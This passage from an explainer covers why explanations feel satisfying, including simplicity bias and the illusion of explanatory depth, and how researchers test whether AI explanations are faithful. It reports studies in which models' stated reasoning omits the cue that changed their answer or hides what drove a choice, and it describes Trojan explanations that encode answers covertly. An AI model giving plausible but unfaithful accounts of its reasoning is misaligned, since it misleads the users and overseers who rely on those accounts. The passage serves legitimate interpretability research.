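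This reply defends understanding but not the feeling of understanding. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher, partly defends the feeling. Roughly, he holds that it is as reliable as the beliefs a person brings to an explanation. The doctors went wrong because they had false beliefs about the body, so an explanation that fitted those beliefs felt right. A modern doctor's feeling that a diagnosis makes sense of the symptoms deserves more weight because it rests on more accurate beliefs.

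Trout's main claim also allows the feeling to be some evidence. A cough is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cold, but someone who coughs is more likely to have one. Liquin and Lombrozo's fourth study suggests that satisfaction is a sign of this kind, since people found good explanations more satisfying than circular ones. Satisfaction was a much weaker guide to how much they had learned, and none of the studies tested whether people can feel the difference between a true explanation and an equally well-constructed false one, like those in Trout's historical cases.

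### Stopping too soon

Even a fairly reliable feeling can do harm if someone else learns how to produce it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued in 2021 that people use a feeling of clarity to decide when they have thought about something enough. They need some such signal because nobody has time to investigate everything. But an explanation that feels clear can end an inquiry too early, and anyone who wants to stop people asking questions has a reason to make things feel clear. Conspiracy theories create this feeling by connecting many events to one hidden cause. Nguyen thinks official scores and rankings can have a similar effect, because a single number makes a complicated matter look settled.

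Liquin and Lombrozo agree that an echo chamber, in which people hear only from those who share their views, could exploit the gap between feeling that one has learned and actually learning. However, their second study doesn't fit the simplest version of Nguyen's argument. People were less curious about a question after reading the answer, but their curiosity fell by about the same amount however satisfying they found the answer. More satisfied people were also more eager to learn more about the topic.

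Nguyen could reply that people can be curious about a topic without being willing to question what they have just read. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may read about it every night without doubting it. The studies asked people how curious they were about further questions, but didn't give them a chance to check whether the explanation was true.

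## Features that make explanations satisfying, and when they mislead

Making an explanation simple, mentioning the brain, or giving the fact a scientific name can make the explanation feel clear. A feature that makes people prefer one explanation to another, such as simplicity or breadth, is called an explanatory virtue. Lombrozo uses "explanatory vice" for a feature that improves people's opinion of an explanation when it shouldn't. The same feature can be a virtue in one case and a vice in another, so it helps to ask when each feature is a sign that an explanation is true.

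### One disease or two

Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer simple explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested how far people follow it by asking students to act as doctors to aliens. One alien has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, a second causes only the sore minttels, and a third causes only the spots. Among students who didn't know how common these diseases were, 96% found the first disease alone the most satisfying explanation.

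That is a sensible choice if the diseases are equally common. If each affects 50 of the 750 aliens, only about 3 aliens will have both Morad's and a Humel infection, compared with 50 who have Tritchet's.

In a second experiment, 144 students learned how common each disease was. In one version, 50 aliens had Tritchet's, 268 had Morad's and 280 had a Humel infection. We can work out Treda's chances as follows:

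1. The probability that an alien has Tritchet's is 50/750, or 6.7%.
2. If having one disease doesn't affect the chance of having another, the probability of Morad's and a Humel infection together is 268/750 × 280/750, or 13.3%. That is about 100 aliens.
3. All of these aliens have both symptoms, and no other aliens do. So Treda is twice as likely to have the two diseases as to have Tritchet's. (About 7 aliens have all three diseases and count in both groups.)

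Even so, 67% of the students who saw these numbers chose Tritchet's. The table shows the results for five of the eight versions and for a third experiment, in which 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens instead of reading totals. The second column shows the results expected if people chose each explanation in proportion to its probability.

| Odds of Tritchet's against the two diseases | Proportional choice of Tritchet's | Chose Tritchet's (totals) | Chose Tritchet's (pictures) |
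|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% | – |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo later summarised the second experiment as showing that most people didn't choose the two diseases until they were ten times as likely as the single disease. But the experiment tested no ratios between three and ten, so the turning point could be anywhere in that range. Her statistical model implies a turning point of about five. In that model, students took the numbers into account about as much as they should, but started out favouring the simple explanation by about 4 to 1.

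Proportional choice is also a fairly lenient standard for the students. If they only wanted the right diagnosis, they would always choose the likelier explanation, and none would choose Tritchet's at odds of 1 to 2.

The students apparently didn't think to do the calculation here, though 69% of them correctly solved a problem that required the same one. In a fourth experiment, with odds of 2 to 3, Lombrozo told some students how many aliens had each pair of diseases, and only 17% of them chose Tritchet's. When asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one, 46% of students still chose Tritchet's, which isn't reliably different from the original 61%. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for probabilities they haven't worked out.

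Choosing the simple explanation may also have distorted students' memories. In the third experiment, when the odds were 1 to 2, about 7% of the aliens had Tritchet's. Students who chose Tritchet's as the explanation estimated 19% on average, while those who chose the two diseases estimated 8%.

### Which causes people count

A simple explanation might be one with few causes, or one that leaves few causes unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo separated these two ideas in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017). Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. Depression may have caused the insomnia and poor appetite, or they may have arisen separately. The explanation that includes depression has three causes but leaves only the depression unexplained. The other has just two causes, the insomnia and the poor appetite, but leaves both unexplained.

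In an alien version of this case, 83% of people chose the explanation with a single underlying disease, although it had more causes in total. In a comparison case, one disease might or might not have caused another, which caused the symptoms. Both explanations left one cause unexplained, and people were about evenly split. This experiment had only 36 participants after exclusions, but a larger one with 291 had similar results. In one version, 69% chose the underlying disease even though participants had seen twice as many aliens whose two diseases had arisen separately as aliens with the underlying disease.

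Participants rarely mentioned simplicity when they gave reasons for their choices. About half of those who signed up failed checks of whether they had read the material properly, so these results apply to careful readers.

Pacer and Lombrozo also tested the effect on memory by varying the order of the tasks. When the evidence didn't favour the underlying disease, people who chose it exaggerated the evidence for it more if they explained the symptoms before estimating how common the diseases were. So explaining seems to have caused at least part of the distortion.

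Knowing about an underlying cause is often useful. Treating Billy's depression, for example, might cure both his insomnia and his poor appetite. This fits Explanation for Export, the proposal that explanations should carry information people can use elsewhere. In a final experiment, people favoured the underlying disease more when it more reliably caused the other two diseases. But a useful explanation can still be false. Most of the aliens with Treda's pair of diseases did not have the underlying disease, so a doctor who assumed that Treda had it would probably treat her for something she didn't have.

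A cautious doctor could have given a better answer, but the experiment didn't offer it. Only aliens with both intermediate diseases could have Treda's symptoms, so the doctor could diagnose both diseases for certain and say nothing about what caused them. Sober (2026), in *Ockham’s Razor*, calls this the "razor of silence" and contrasts it with a "razor of denial", which says that the extra cause is absent. Silence is always safe because leaving out part of a claim can't make it less probable, but we need evidence to say that the extra cause is absent.

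### Why a simple explanation might be true

Newton thought simplicity was a guide to truth because God had created the laws of nature. Philosophers who want a secular reason often appeal to inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a detective uses to identify a culprit. They distinguish how "lovely" an explanation is, meaning how well it would explain the evidence if it were true, from how likely it is to be true. People who reason this way treat loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

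One way to measure part of loveliness is a formula for explanatory power, which Lombrozo says matched people's judgments of explanations in a simple task better than its rivals did. If h is the explanation and t is what it explains, then

power = [P(h given t) − P(h given not t)] ÷ [P(h given t) + P(h given not t)]

For Treda, t is having both symptoms. Every alien with Tritchet's has both symptoms, so P(h given not t) is 0 and Tritchet's has a power of 1, the maximum. The two-disease explanation also has a power of 1, for the same reason. So the two explanations are equally powerful, even when one is ten times as likely as the other.

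So critics ask why loveliness should indicate truth at all. The best argument that simplicity does is the Bayesian Occam's razor, named after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads in 6 of 10 tosses. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Another is that it has some unknown bias, anywhere from always tails to always heads.

The second hypothesis can fit the result better, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a 25% chance of giving exactly six heads, compared with 21% for a fair coin. But the hypothesis doesn't specify a bias of 60%. If we treat every bias as equally likely, the average chance of exactly six heads is 1 in 11, or 9%. The result therefore favours the fair coin by more than 2 to 1. Nine heads would strongly favour the second hypothesis, because a fair coin gives nine heads only 1% of the time.

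The flexible hypothesis gets less support from the data because it spreads its probability over many possible results. This holds even if we don't assume that the world is simple. People seem to reason in roughly this way. *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols, 2018) found in two experiments that people mark down flexible hypotheses, even ones they could tune to fit the data better. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* similarly found, in preregistered experiments, that people's preference for simpler explanations of uncertain data matched theories that penalise flexibility.

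However, this doesn't justify choosing Tritchet's for Treda. Neither diagnosis is flexible, because she would certainly have both symptoms under either one, and the students already had the information to work out which was more likely. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) argue in *Simplicity beyond probability* that simplicity affects how people evaluate explanations, and not only because it is a clue to probability.

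Other defences of simplicity also depend on the circumstances. Sober says that a correlation between two kinds of event is evidence that they have a common cause, but that this argument relies on assumptions about the particular case. He also describes the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's work on models with adjustable numbers. A complicated model can fit existing data perfectly and then predict new data badly, because it has fitted accidents in the data as well as real patterns. This is a reason to trust a simpler model's predictions, which is not quite the same as believing that the model is true.

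Some philosophers go further and would give a good explanation more credit than Bayes' rule allows. Lombrozo reports simulations in which this strategy worked better for someone who wants to be mostly right in the short term, although Bayes' rule minimises average inaccuracy in the long run. A doctor who must act today might reasonably care more about the short term.

### When people want more causes

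People sometimes prefer complex explanations to simple ones. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes a 2017 study in which Zemla and colleagues asked real questions, such as why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Another was that people were living longer and richer couples could pay the fine. People preferred an answer that combined the two to either one alone. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* reports that Zemla and colleagues first noticed this preference in explanations from Reddit and then confirmed it in a controlled experiment.

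This is compatible with the alien studies. The two diagnoses of Treda are alternatives, since one disease is enough to explain her symptoms. The reasons for China's population are partial causes that can all apply, so someone who gives only one may have left out most of the answer. Wanting more causes is reasonable here, provided there is evidence for each.

Extra claims can still mislead people by making a story seem more probable, even though each one is another chance to be wrong. Lombrozo cites a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people judged it more probable that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off diplomatic relations with it than that the United States would break off relations at all. Every break that follows an invasion is also a break, so the longer story can't be more probable. But the invasion makes the break easier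 to believe in because it supplies a good reason for it.

Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In their first study, 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year. Some read one piece of good news, such as the university entering a national top twenty, and others read three. Those who read three expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex (5.59 versus 4.95 on a nine-point scale). The same pattern appeared when people wrote their own explanations and when they rated other people's.

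The difference in the first study is small, and part of it may be reasonable, since three facts can easily have more causes than one fact can. But expecting a cause to be as big or complicated as its effect is unreliable as a general rule. A dropped match can burn down a city, and anyone who relies on this rule will be reluctant to believe that one did.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference was strongest when people chose between one and two causes for two separate effects, as in Treda's case. It was weaker when the complex explanation had two causes working together to produce one effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the complex explanation.

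### Predictions nobody has checked

People generally like an explanation that accounts for more of what they have observed. This preference helped some people find the rule for glorps and drents. But people tend to like an explanation less if it also predicts something they haven't observed yet.

Lombrozo gives an example based on experiments by Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2011). A patient has abnormal levels of alanine in the blood. A disease called Vellereum always causes abnormal alanine. Another disease, Pythium, always causes abnormal alanine and valine. Nobody has the valine results yet. The question is which disease is more likely.

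If the diseases are equally common, neither is more likely. Out of 100 patients whose abnormal alanine comes from one of these diseases, about 50 will have each, and a test result nobody has seen can't change that. Yet people reliably preferred Vellereum, the disease that implied nothing about valine. Researchers later found the same bias in children.

There is some evidence that people guess the missing result. They reason that abnormal valine is rare, conclude that this patient's valine is probably normal, and then count their guess as evidence against Pythium. This reasoning would be a mistake if they knew that the diseases were equally common, because the rarity of Pythium is part of what makes abnormal valine rare, and they would be counting that rarity twice. It is more sensible if they don't know how common the diseases are, because Pythium can't be more common than abnormal valine,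 so if abnormal valine is very rare, Pythium must be too.

Either way, the bias is bad for anyone trying to find the truth. Doctors could use the valine prediction to test for Pythium, but people count the prediction against the explanation before anyone has tested it.

### Brains, purposes and labels

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to judge good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations also contained mostly irrelevant neuroscience. According to Lombrozo, people could generally tell the good explanations from the bad ones, but the neuroscience made the bad ones seem less bad to non-experts. Later studies found that people think better of an explanation when it mentions the brain and when it is longer. People also think better of a scientific abstract when it contains irrelevant mathematics.

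Lombrozo suggests that these preferences may be side effects of reasonable habits. Technical language is often a sign that someone knows the subject, and longer explanations usually contain more information. Readers may assume that jargon points to a proper explanation they could find if they looked. This fits the finding that people like irrelevant detail because they believe it has taught them something. These habits mislead readers when a writer adds technical detail without reasons, and non-experts are the least able to notice.

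Explanations that cite a purpose can mislead people in a similar way. Young children will say that mountains are for climbing. Adults usually know better, but under time pressure they sometimes accept that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesise. This may be because a good fit between a thing and its use is often evidence of a purpose. Inferring a purpose from fit is right for corkscrews and, because of natural selection, for eyes, but wrong for the sun.

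Sometimes a technical word adds no information at all. "Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen" sounds like an explanation, but a carcinogen is just something that promotes cancer. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, compared statements like this with openly circular ones ("because it is a substance that promotes cancer") and real explanations ("because its metabolic products damage cell DNA"). They tested 50 students in Chile and 51 in Russia. These are the average satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 7, implied by their statistical model:

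| Type of explanation | Chile | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Openly circular | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Label | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Real | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Students preferred a real explanation to a label, but they clearly preferred a label to no explanation. Aslanov and Guerra expected labels to satisfy students less if they knew what the words meant, because they could spot the repetition. They found no reliable difference, but they calculated that a study of this size had only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed. Knowing the definition may therefore still make labels slightly less satisfying.

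Labels are often useful. If a doctor says that a patient has a fever because he has malaria, we learn how he probably caught it, which drugs might work and what may happen next. We learn much less from "carcinogen", but a reader who has seen many informative labels may assume that this one is informative too.

In the best-known experiment from Ellen Langer's 1978 research on empty reasons, a stranger asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. "Because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason when the stranger had only a few pages, but not when they had many. The experiment measured whether people would do a small favour, which they may grant without thinking about the reason at all, so it doesn't show that people will accept anything after "because", as is sometimes claimed. People were much harder to please when they had to rate an empty explanation, as with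 the glenta.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they understand fairly well how a zip works until they try to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Participants first rated how well they understood various devices, such as zips, helicopters and cylinder locks, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then explained step by step how a device works and rated their understanding again. Next they tried to answer a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick the lock or how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. They then gave another rating. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated both how well they had understood the device at the start and how well they understood it now.

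The ratings started fairly high, fell after people tried to explain the device, and fell further after the question. After reading the expert's explanation, people judged that their original understanding had been shallow but that they now understood the device much better.

The illusion is mostly absent when people rate their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories, which suggests that not every difficult task makes people more modest. It does appear for natural processes, such as tides and rainbows, and for political policies. This may be because people think about such things in general terms and mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it works. For example, most people know that a zip joins two pieces of fabric, but few can say what the slider does to the teeth. Explaining how a policy would work also lowers people's ratings of their understanding more than giving reasons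 for supporting it does.

The illusion and satisfaction with an explanation can both make people think they understand more than they do, but they arise at different times. People give their first rating before anyone has explained anything to them, so they are misjudging what they already know. Satisfaction is a response to an explanation they have just received. People under the illusion may not ask how a zip works at all, while those who do ask may stop too early if a poor answer satisfies them.

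## What makes an explanation of an AI system faithful

An explanation of an AI system's output is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the output. Someone who doubts an explanation of a zip can take the zip apart and look, but an explanation of an AI system's output is harder to check because the process behind it may involve billions of multiplications. Researchers have invented several tests of faithfulness, and each of them misses something.

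### Describing the model and convincing the reader

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some accuracy to suit the reader. For example, a decision tree (a flow chart of questions) that is 40 questions deep may imitate a model closely but be too large for anyone to understand. Cutting it to 10 makes it readable but less accurate. Herman suggests building the accurate version first and then simplifying it, so that researchers control how much accuracy they give up.

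Herman worried about testing explanations on people. Users trust an explanation more when it matches their expectations, so if those expectations are wrong, explanations that repeat the mistake score higher. Other researchers then copy the highest-scoring methods, which spreads the bias.

Jacovi and Goldberg take a stricter view and conclude that human judgment has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons written by people doesn't work either, because those reasons show what the model should have relied on. A faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the mistaken process. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached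 it. They think this may be the worst combination, since the judge will act on reasons the model never used.

Experimental evidence suggests that making explanations more plausible doesn't make them faithful. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained models to recognise clothing in pictures that also contained a misleading clue, such as a coloured square usually paired with one kind of clothing. Some of their training methods pushed the saliency maps towards the clothing, where a person would expect them to be. These methods increased the share of the map on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The more plausible maps didn't reliably do better on tests of faithfulness.

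Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness comes in degrees, so they see little point in proving a method unfaithful by finding one case where it fails, as researchers kept doing. They think it would be more useful to know where a method is faithful enough to rely on. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others.

### Deleting the cited words

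If a model relied on certain words, removing them should change its output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets, turned this idea into two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its answer after reading the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation cites. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

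Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a film review is positive, and the explanation highlights the word "superb". Without that word the probability falls to 35%, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only that word it is 85%, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A high comprehensiveness score is good, but a low sufficiency score is better than a high one, despite its name, because it measures the drop in probability when the model is given only the highlighted words. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the probability rose when the words were removed, which would be odd if the prediction were based on them.

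Some methods give every word a score instead of picking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the falls in the model's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a simpler version that counts how often the answer changes. The table shows DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that govern how much it draws on each word, and a gradient measures how much a tiny change to a word would change the output.

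| Source of the word scores | Agreement with words people highlighted | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed best with people. LIME did best on both deletion scores but agreed with people barely more than random scores did. The two standards don't always conflict, since LIME also agreed best with people on two of the other six datasets.

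A low comprehensiveness score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. If the review also calls the film "brilliant", the model's confidence may stay high when "superb" is removed, even though the model used both words. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently.

Deleting words can also leave a text unlike anything the model learned from. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine a model that learns to rate single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces the word with a blank marker. The model never saw this marker in training, so its response depends largely on accidents, such as the random numbers it started from, and the explanation's score partly measures those accidents.

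Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on extra copies of the texts with most of the words missing. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. But only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, and the explanations then describe the retrained model rather than the original.

Large language models are also harder to test by removing words from the text. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that they may give the same answer after a researcher removes every word that expresses a feeling, because they can rely on what they learned in training. They may also refuse to answer when the text looks strange, or change their answer because a comma is missing.

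Deletion scores can also disagree with each other. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explanations that do best on one score may do worst on sufficiency. For images, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a plainly incorrect saliency map, Fake-CAM, that can beat leading methods on existing scores.

A perfect sufficiency score can still mislead. In some systems, one component highlights words and another answers using only those words, so the highlighted words are always sufficient. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also by Jacovi and Goldberg, warns that the first component might determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it could highlight the beginning of a review to mean "positive" and the end to mean "negative". A user would think the words mattered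 when only their position did. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

To test whether a system's highlights could encode its answers in their positions, researchers trained another program to guess the answers from those positions alone. For one system and one set of film reviews, the program was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't show that the system used the positions, but the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't rule that out.

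### Scrambling the model

A saliency map should depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by destroying what the model had learned:

1. Take a trained image model and make a saliency map for a picture, say of a bird.
2. Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back.
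3. Make a new map at each stage and compare it with the original.

Randomising all of a model's weights erases what it learned about birds. If the saliency map still looks the same afterwards, it can't have been showing what the model had learned about them. In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on pictures with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

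When the researchers scrambled the model's weights, maps made from simple gradients changed, as they should, but maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation barely did. The Guided Backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Such maps convince people because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird".

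Failing this test seems to prove much more than passing it does. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that produced random dots, which explain nothing, would get an excellent score because two sets of random dots don't resemble each other.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful either. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of pictures to see which parts affected the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat simple gradients. They argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a model's later layers are scrambled. If the early layers don't respond to the grass in a picture of a golf course, the grass can't affect the output whatever the later layers do, so the map should leave it blank before and after the scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found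 that results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test.

The test is of little use for checking a chatbot's explanation of its own answer, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish. Its explanations would change completely even if the original ones were false.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can test a model's own explanation by influencing its answer. Suppose a language model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding "My professor thinks it's C", and the model answers C. If the model explains its new answer by discussing the merits of C and never mentions the professor, the explanation has left out what changed the answer.

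The experiment measures how often the model's explanation mentions the cue when the cue changes the model's answer. If the cue changes 50 answers and the explanations for 15 of them mention it, the result is 30%. A careful experiment also repeats the questions without the cue, because language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of the 50 changes may be due to chance.

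Turpin and colleagues used planted cues in 2023 to study models' explanations. Chen and colleagues used them in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and found that, as their title puts it, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites a study in which biasing features in the input made models' stated reasoning systematically unfaithful.

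If the explanation leaves out the cue, that is good evidence that it is incomplete, because the researchers know the cue changed the answer. But the test covers only the influences they plant. A model whose explanations always mention the professor might still give the wrong reasons for choosing one medical diagnosis over another. Its explanations might also mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion affected the answer.

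In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne and colleagues also point out that the test works only if the cue fools the model, which happens less often as models improve. If a model ignores the professor, researchers have nothing to measure, but its explanations could be as unfaithful as before. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it said it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of the model's reasoning.

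Newer methods can test reasoning traces without a cue. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the trace to a second model and measures how uncertain that model remains about the answer. It also blocks parts of the original model's attention and measures how the answer changes. One of the blocking measures was too biased to use alone. A trace could also make the answer obvious to the second model even if the original model reached it another way.

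### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on catching a model out. They start from the idea that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at guessing what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call the ease of predicting a model's outputs simulatability. The test has five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its answer.
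2. The researchers choose a second patient who differs from him in one or two ways, such as age.
3. Another language model, the predictor, reads both descriptions and the first answer, but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model will answer for the second patient.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model answers for the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions.

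If the explanation cites the patient's age, the predictor should be better at guessing what happens when the age changes. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations provided 30% of the possible improvement. A rise from 90% to 93% would also be a gain of 0.30. A gain of 1 means explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative gain means they make predictions worse.

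The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered subjects such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers mostly took the second question in each pair from real records, partly to avoid unnatural inputs like those that deletion tests produce.

Every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of extra accuracy. The average gain across models was 6.0% for the moral dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes. Larger models gave better explanations in some families, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

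However, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all the predictors were wrong when they used them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

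The explanation in that case seems to hide a preference about whom to save, but most misleading explanations probably have a more ordinary cause. When models judged people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not if race or sex did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts.

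A model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly, so some of the shortfall is due to chance. For Gemma 3 27B, that part is small, because a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have scored 91.0%, while the explanations scored 34.9%.

All five predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show that a doctor or a loan applicant who read these explanations would predict a model's behaviour any better. People might skim an explanation or be swayed by its tone. They might also notice things the predictors missed, and the researchers say their predictors weren't the most capable models available.

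### Self-knowledge or a good guess

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if its writer knew nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another family's explanation |
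|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Gemma 3 showed the advantage without producing a reasoning trace, so the knowledge doesn't come only from rereading a trace.

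This is evidence against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that a language model has no access to the process behind its output and produces an explanation in the same way as any other text. But the advantage is small, since in every family another model's explanation provided nearly nine tenths of the gain or more. The outside explanation may often be accurate, because models from different companies could well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. Even so, most of the gain doesn't require self-knowledge, so a gain of 30% doesn't by itself show that a model has any.

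### Whether prediction is enough

This test of faithfulness overlaps with helpfulness, since helping someone predict what a model will do is one way to help them. The two remain partly separate because the test concerns what the model will do, not what the right answer is. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system highlights punctuation when its output is wrong, which helps users decide whether to trust it. But the highlighting wouldn't help them predict how the output would change if someone edited the text, so it should fail the test.

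But the score, like helpfulness, depends on the reader. The complete list of 200 weights that Dana's bank uses is perfectly faithful, whoever reads it. A predictor that can do the arithmetic would forecast every decision from it, but one that can't might do no better than it would without the list. Averaging over five predictors makes the score less dependent on any one reader, but a low score can still mean either that the explanation was false or that the predictors couldn't use it.

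People can also predict well from an explanation that doesn't describe the process. Suppose the bank blamed all its refusals on low income. If most applicants with low incomes also had high card balances, anyone who believed the bank would predict most of its decisions correctly. They would be wrong about an applicant with a low income and no card debt. Mayne and colleagues' pairs differ in only one or two respects, so they will include some cases like this. But where two features usually go together, real records contain few people who have one without the other, so it will be hard to tell from the test which feature the model used.

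Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar argument about a different technique. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to turn a language model's internal state into an English description, and another to reconstruct the state from that description. The description counts as successful if the reconstruction is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify a state without accurately describing what the state does, just as a passport number identifies a traveller without describing her.

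Some researchers prefer to test an explanation by intervening in the model. In another group's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The explanation was that the model first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the claim that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, which correct predictions alone could not establish.

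Intervention also has a weakness, as Šekrst and Geld accept. The researchers found the Texas feature in a simpler model they had trained to imitate Claude, so the explanation partly depends on how good the imitation was. Explaining the answer to a single question also took a lot of human effort, so nobody could do it for every answer a chatbot gives.

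## Why a faithful explanation need not satisfy

The list of 200 weights is a perfectly faithful explanation of Dana's refusal, and it would probably frustrate her. The story about her low income is false and would probably satisfy her. A short argument suggests that we should expect mismatches like these:

1. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a system. It depends on what the system did.
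2. Satisfaction is a relation between an explanation and a person. It depends on what the person knows, expects and wants to find out.
3. What the system did doesn't settle how a person will react to an account of it, and the person's reaction doesn't settle what the system did.
4. So an explanation can be faithful without being satisfying, and satisfying without being faithful.

We can check the third premise by changing one thing at a time. Suppose Dana reads that her card balances are high and that she missed two payments, but the bank secretly uses a different model, which refused her because of her income. She reads the same words and feels just as satisfied, but the explanation is no longer faithful. We could instead keep the model and the list of weights, and replace Dana with a statistician who enjoys reading such lists. The list is as faithful as before, but now it may satisfy its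 reader.

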